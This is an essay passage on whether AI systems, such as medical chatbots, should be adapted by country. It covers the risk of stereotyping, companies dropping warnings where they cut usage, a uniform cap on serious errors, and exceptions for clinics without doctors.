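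Critics can reply that a country is too crude a unit for adapting an AI system. A company that gives Indonesians more deferential wording because Indonesia has a high average score on some measure is stereotyping the many who don't fit that average, and the evidence for such adaptations is thin. Researchers have yet to confirm even the contrast between Brazilian and Japanese reactions to a human-like chatbot. Adapting to what the system can observe, such as the user's language or whether the user is a nurse or a patient, avoids most of this problem, and letting users change the setting would help with the rest.

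The more serious objection is that users in different countries may not be equally protected. A company that measures success by how much people use its product may find that warnings reduce use in one country and remove the warnings there. Those users could be the ones with the weakest regulator and no doctor to ask. Calling the removal a cultural adaptation would make it hard to challenge.

The company could set the same limit in every country on how many serious errors users accept per million answers, and let each local team choose the wording, training or checks to meet it. In a country where the system is wrong twice as often, the team would need stronger safeguards or a better model before release.

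A strict limit can leave some patients worse off. In a clinic with no doctor, an AI that fails to meet the limit may still be more accurate than anyone else patients could see. An exception may be justified there if the company has compared the AI with the care patients actually receive and tells the clinic the AI's error rate in the local language.
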